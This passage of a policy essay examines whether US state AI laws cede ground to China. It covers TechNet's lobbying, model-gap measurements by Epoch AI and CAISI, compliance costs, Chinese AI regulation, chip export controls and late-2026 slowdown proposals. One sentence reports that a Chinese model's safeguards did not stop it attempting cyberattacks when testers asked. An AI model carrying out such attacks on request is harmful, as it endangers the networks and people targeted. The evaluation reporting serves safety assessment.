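| December 2025 | TechNet on the executive order | "America's ability to compete globally" |
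| 2026 | TechNet on its yearly policy principles | "global race for technology leadership" |
| June 2026 | TechNet on a draft House bill | "American innovation and competitiveness" |
| June 2026 | TechNet on an order about AI and cybersecurity | "America's leadership in AI innovation" |

In 2023 TechNet mentioned China to senators but not in its public advertising. It did not follow that pattern in 2025, when it mentioned China in its June press release but not in its October filing to the White House.

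In *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner in April, TechNet's AI policy lead, Liz O'Bagy, made the same argument as Moore. She warned of losing leadership to "foreign competitors" without naming any. But she also asked for more regulation than TechNet's slogans might suggest. She wrote that developers of the most advanced models should face stronger expectations on testing and security, and that companies should document how they train and monitor advanced systems. She objected to 50 states setting such rules separately.

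In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the ban covered laws "targeting the development of AI models," and large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft was much closer to TechNet's March 2025 request than the House moratorium had been. TechNet said it "should help advance the long-overdue conversation," but did not endorse it. Later that month TechNet announced support for a package of federal bills on AI education, data and energy.

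TechNet argued differently in California, where two of its 2026 letters on AI bills mention neither China nor American competitiveness. In January it led a coalition against a bill to tighten the state's law on companion chatbots, which had taken effect only that month. TechNet's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) objects that the bill would make companies liable for a single failure to block sexual content, however careful they had been, before anyone had seen how the existing law worked. TechNet's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), sent in June, requests changes to a bill on labeling AI-generated performers in advertisements, including a narrower definition, 30 days to correct mistakes, and a $25,000 cap on penalties.

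Both bills would nevertheless count toward the totals of AI-related state bills that TechNet cites in Washington. A label on an advertisement seems unlikely to slow the training of a frontier model, so the number of state AI bills is a poor measure of how much the states are helping China.

By September Congress had still not passed a framework, and California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards. If Congress or a federal agency adopts such standards, the patchwork of state rules for frontier developers will shrink without preemption.

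On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Reuters later listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All but SpaceX have been TechNet members, but TechNet appears to have made no public statement on the accord.

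In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described preemption as a fight that technology companies had lost "in the Senate and in Connecticut." It named the head of CCIA, not TechNet, as the leader of the industry side. In early December, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption on a panel, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). By then Congress was considering a federal "floor," a minimum standard that states may exceed. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* found that none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

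## Critics' replies and the evidence on each step

Few critics of the China argument address TechNet by name. Consumer Watchdog and the Revolving Door Project do, but they mainly object to its record on state bills. Transformer's history of the AI race narrative names OpenAI, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, among others. House Democrats have replied to unnamed "proponents" of a ban on state AI laws, and a Heritage Foundation commentary replies to "supporters of preemption." These replies apply to TechNet only where it makes the same claims, and it has often stopped short of saying that state laws help China.

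### How close the race is

An article in Transformer argues that Washington has misread what China wants from AI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through existing industries, mostly to lift the economy and cope with demographic change. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint to AGI would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the paper behind the article, calls the story of a race to "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead that the winner never loses) a "dangerous fiction," partly because believing in such a race could start one.

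This is good evidence about the Chinese government's plans, but Chinese companies can catch up without one. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that these companies have much less money than their American rivals: Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some defenders of the race narrative define winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." If he is right, a Chinese drive for adoption is also a way of racing.

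Most careful measurements put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI (2026) found that the model scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is a US agency and so not neutral, but it chose its tests in advance, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

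Other reports make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found the top US and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its rank in tests of front-end coding. A week later, British and American government testers reported a much larger gap in hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed an average of 28.5.

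All of these findings could be correct. When the best models have nearly mastered a test, an older model can score almost as well as a new one, so a small gap in scores can hide many months of progress. A model can also be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at breaking into networks. The estimated gap in months also depends on the method. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. An analyst has to compare it with the next model above or below, or fit curves to both countries' results.

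The gap between US and Chinese models has varied during 2026 without closing. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. Ahmed's reasons included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

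China is a close competitor, as TechNet says, but it has not caught up. If the American lead is seven or eight months, a rule would have to delay American developers by months to change who is ahead.

Chips probably matter more to that lead than any state law. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs, with fewer advanced chips and less capital, would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. The federal government controls chip exports, so a California disclosure law does not affect how many chips China can buy.

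### How much the lead matters

In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins." China's main economic planning body has made a more modest comparison, likening AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies enriched the countries that used them widely, including many that did not invent them. If AI is like electricity, having the best model a few months early is worth much less than TechNet implies when it talks about leadership.

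The hacking tests are evidence on the other side. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best US models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In hacking, a lead of months can determine whether a model takes over its target. The lead therefore seems to matter a good deal for security. Its importance for prosperity is less clear, because price matters too. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, so American companies could lose customers even if they had the best model.

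### Whether state rules slow American developers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the defenders' case to Congress in May 2025. In his *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (2025), he argued that the United States became the leader in digital technology because Congress left the early internet largely alone, while Europe "decimated" its own industry with rules. He warned that American states were following Europe, and he asked his audience to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. He thought existing laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already covered most harms, and he wanted a moratorium so that American companies could "compete against China and the rest of the world."

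Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes his history in her 2024 article *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, arguing that strict digital rules do not explain why Europe fell behind. She blames weaker capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, less success in attracting foreign talent, and a digital market still divided along national lines. Europe's record is therefore weak evidence that AI safety rules would slow American developers. But TechNet could quote her last point in its favor, since a divided market is what it fears from a patchwork. The comparison is limited, because European companies also face different languages, tax systems and company laws.

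Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and her colleagues cited Bradford when they opposed the House moratorium. In their June 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025), they called it "misguided" to think that the United States could not lead if states protected their citizens. In November, about 80 House Democrats signed a second letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They wrote that claiming innovation requires a ban on state laws "gets the tradeoff exactly backwards" because clear rules give people confidence, though neither letter measures this effect.

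The November letter's best evidence is that companies bound by California's SB 53 accepted it. Anthropic endorsed the law, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the path toward federal harmonization, and Meta called the law "a positive step." If SB 53 threatened their lead over China, these companies would probably have said so, though large companies have reasons to be polite about a law they cannot stop. The letter's signers included Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had asked Newsom to reject SB 1047 the year before. The two bills demanded very different things, so their positions are compatible, and the claim about delay needs fresh evidence for each bill.

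Neither Thierer nor TechNet's main filings on state laws put a figure on compliance costs. Suppose, as a deliberately high estimate, that a frontier developer pays 25 people $400,000 a year each to work only on complying with state laws on frontier models. That costs $10 million a year. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. If the developer trains one such model a year, its compliance staff add at most 10 percent to the cost of training, or 1 percent if the model costs $1 billion. The developer would notice the expense, but it would hardly cause months of delay.

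Lost time is a more serious worry than lost money. If a law delays every release by two weeks for extra testing, the public gets each model two weeks late, but the delays do not add up because the developer can train the next model in the meantime. Two weeks is about 6 percent of an eight-month lead. A law that stopped training, or made developers too afraid of lawsuits to release a model, could shrink the lead far more, so opponents of SB 1047 had a stronger case on this step than opponents of SB 53 did.

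The argument about compliance costs works best for small companies that build products with AI and sell them in many states. It is stronger if Transformer is right that China's real strategy is adoption, because rules that slow adoption would then hurt the United States in the area where China is trying hardest. But the moratorium that TechNet requested in March 2025 covered only laws on developing frontier models. Those laws fall on the companies best able to pay for compliance, not on Thierer's dorm-room entrepreneur, who isn't training a frontier model.

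### Whether China is unburdened

China had regulated AI for years by the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, though with different aims from those of the United States. Defenders of the China argument often imply that Chinese developers face no such rules. After R1's release, Sacks said President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same."

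China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in effect since March 2022, require companies to register algorithms that could sway public opinion and to let users switch off personalized recommendations. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. Before a company offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it has to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The company must use lawfully obtained training data, and its model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and not incite people to subvert the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to keep at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those they sample. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

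In practice, Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with it. California's SB 53 gives the state no such power.

However, the two sets of rules guard against different dangers. The Chinese rules are mainly about political control, fraud and harmful content. The generative AI rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, and they have no counterpart to SB 53's duty to plan for catastrophic risks. Tests of Chinese models are consistent with this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when testers told it to. A defender can therefore correctly say that Chinese developers do not have the same burden, but they still have a substantial one and stayed within months of the frontier while carrying it. That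 weakens the claim that much lighter American rules would decide the race.

AI governance also varies somewhat within China. In *Techno-Federalism*, a 2025 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, Wu argues that the United States and China are both drifting toward fragmented AI governance. American states lead on regulation while the federal government holds back. Authority is more centralized in China, but local governments still play a pivotal part in carrying out AI policies and experimenting with them. Wu adds that technology companies in both countries exploit differences between jurisdictions and increasingly act as "co-regulators."

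If Wu is right, Chinese AI companies also face a patchwork of rules, though it may not be as burdensome as the American one. The AI regulations that Shenzhen and Shanghai passed in 2022 mostly promote the industry. Beijing can also overrule a city far more easily than Washington can overrule a state, and TechNet could fairly say that it wants Congress to do the nearest American equivalent by preempting state laws.

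### Whether rules can help a country compete

The last premise of the China argument is that the loss to the United States outweighs the good a rule does. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, argues the opposite. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that shares the aim of beating China, Dorsey argues that the country whose people use AI most will win. In China, 83 percent of people think AI products do more good than harm, against 39 percent in the United States. Dorsey writes that China's government "can compel adoption; America must persuade." Dorsey cites surveys in which about three-quarters or more of people say they would trust AI more if laws governed it, and census data showing that only about 10 percent of American businesses had adopted AI.

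This argument has gaps. People who tell a pollster they would trust a regulated product may not use it more than they do now. A government's power to force people to use AI does not explain why they like it, so China's 83 percent must have other causes. The argument is also stronger for rules that the public notices, such as protections for children who use chatbots, than for rules on frontier developers' safety plans, which few people will ever read.

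Dorsey would accept preemption once Congress has passed federal standards. TechNet says it wants federal standards too, so they disagree mostly about which should come first. In 2025 TechNet asked for a moratorium before federal standards, and Dorsey thinks that would protect companies from the states before the public got anything in return.

### Opposing chip limits and state laws together

Parts of the industry cite competition with China in opposing both limits on chip sales to China and state safety laws, which looks inconsistent. If the American lead is narrow and vital, the chip limits are probably the best way to keep it, and a company that opposes them has little credibility when it warns that a disclosure law endangers the country. The criticism fits Nvidia best. It also applies to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that counts Amazon and Microsoft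 among its members and, according to Transformer, has resisted tighter controls.

TechNet is less exposed to this criticism. It argued that the Biden administration's diffusion rule, by capping sales to other countries, would send those buyers to Chinese suppliers. It argues against state laws on the grounds that conflicting requirements hold back American companies at home. A person could believe both and still want to keep advanced chips out of China. TechNet has asked the government to "streamline" export controls, which leaves open whether it wants that too. Both of its positions appeal to competition with China, and both would also suit its members commercially.

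Anthropic takes the opposite position on both chip limits and SB 53. It holds that the United States can protect its lead by restricting which chips China can buy, and can then adopt some safety rules at home without losing that lead.

### The slowdown proposals of late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took this reasoning much further and called on AI companies to slow down. He still regarded a Chinese lead as a "grave danger," according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), but wrote that pacing AI globally would "require cooperation with China." In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centers, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*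 (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call to slow down, according to *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Republican leaders responded with the China argument. Trump played down the calls and said the United States was ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited by the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the same newspaper, quoted Chinese experts who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering."

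The argument is strongest against a one-sided halt. If American companies stopped for eight months and Chinese ones did not, the American lead could disappear, and Chinese experts have given little reason to expect their companies to stop. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). But a reporting law is very different from a halt, and Johnson's objection to a halt is no reason to oppose a reporting law. He rejected a "moratorium" on AI development, whereas the one TechNet wanted in 2025 was on state laws.

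Meanwhile, the two governments have started to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House in September to a forum that would meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

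None of this obliges developers in either country to do anything yet. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. If the talks led both countries to require similar tests before release, U.S. opponents of such tests would have to argue that China was not enforcing its requirement, since they could no longer say that China had no equal burden.
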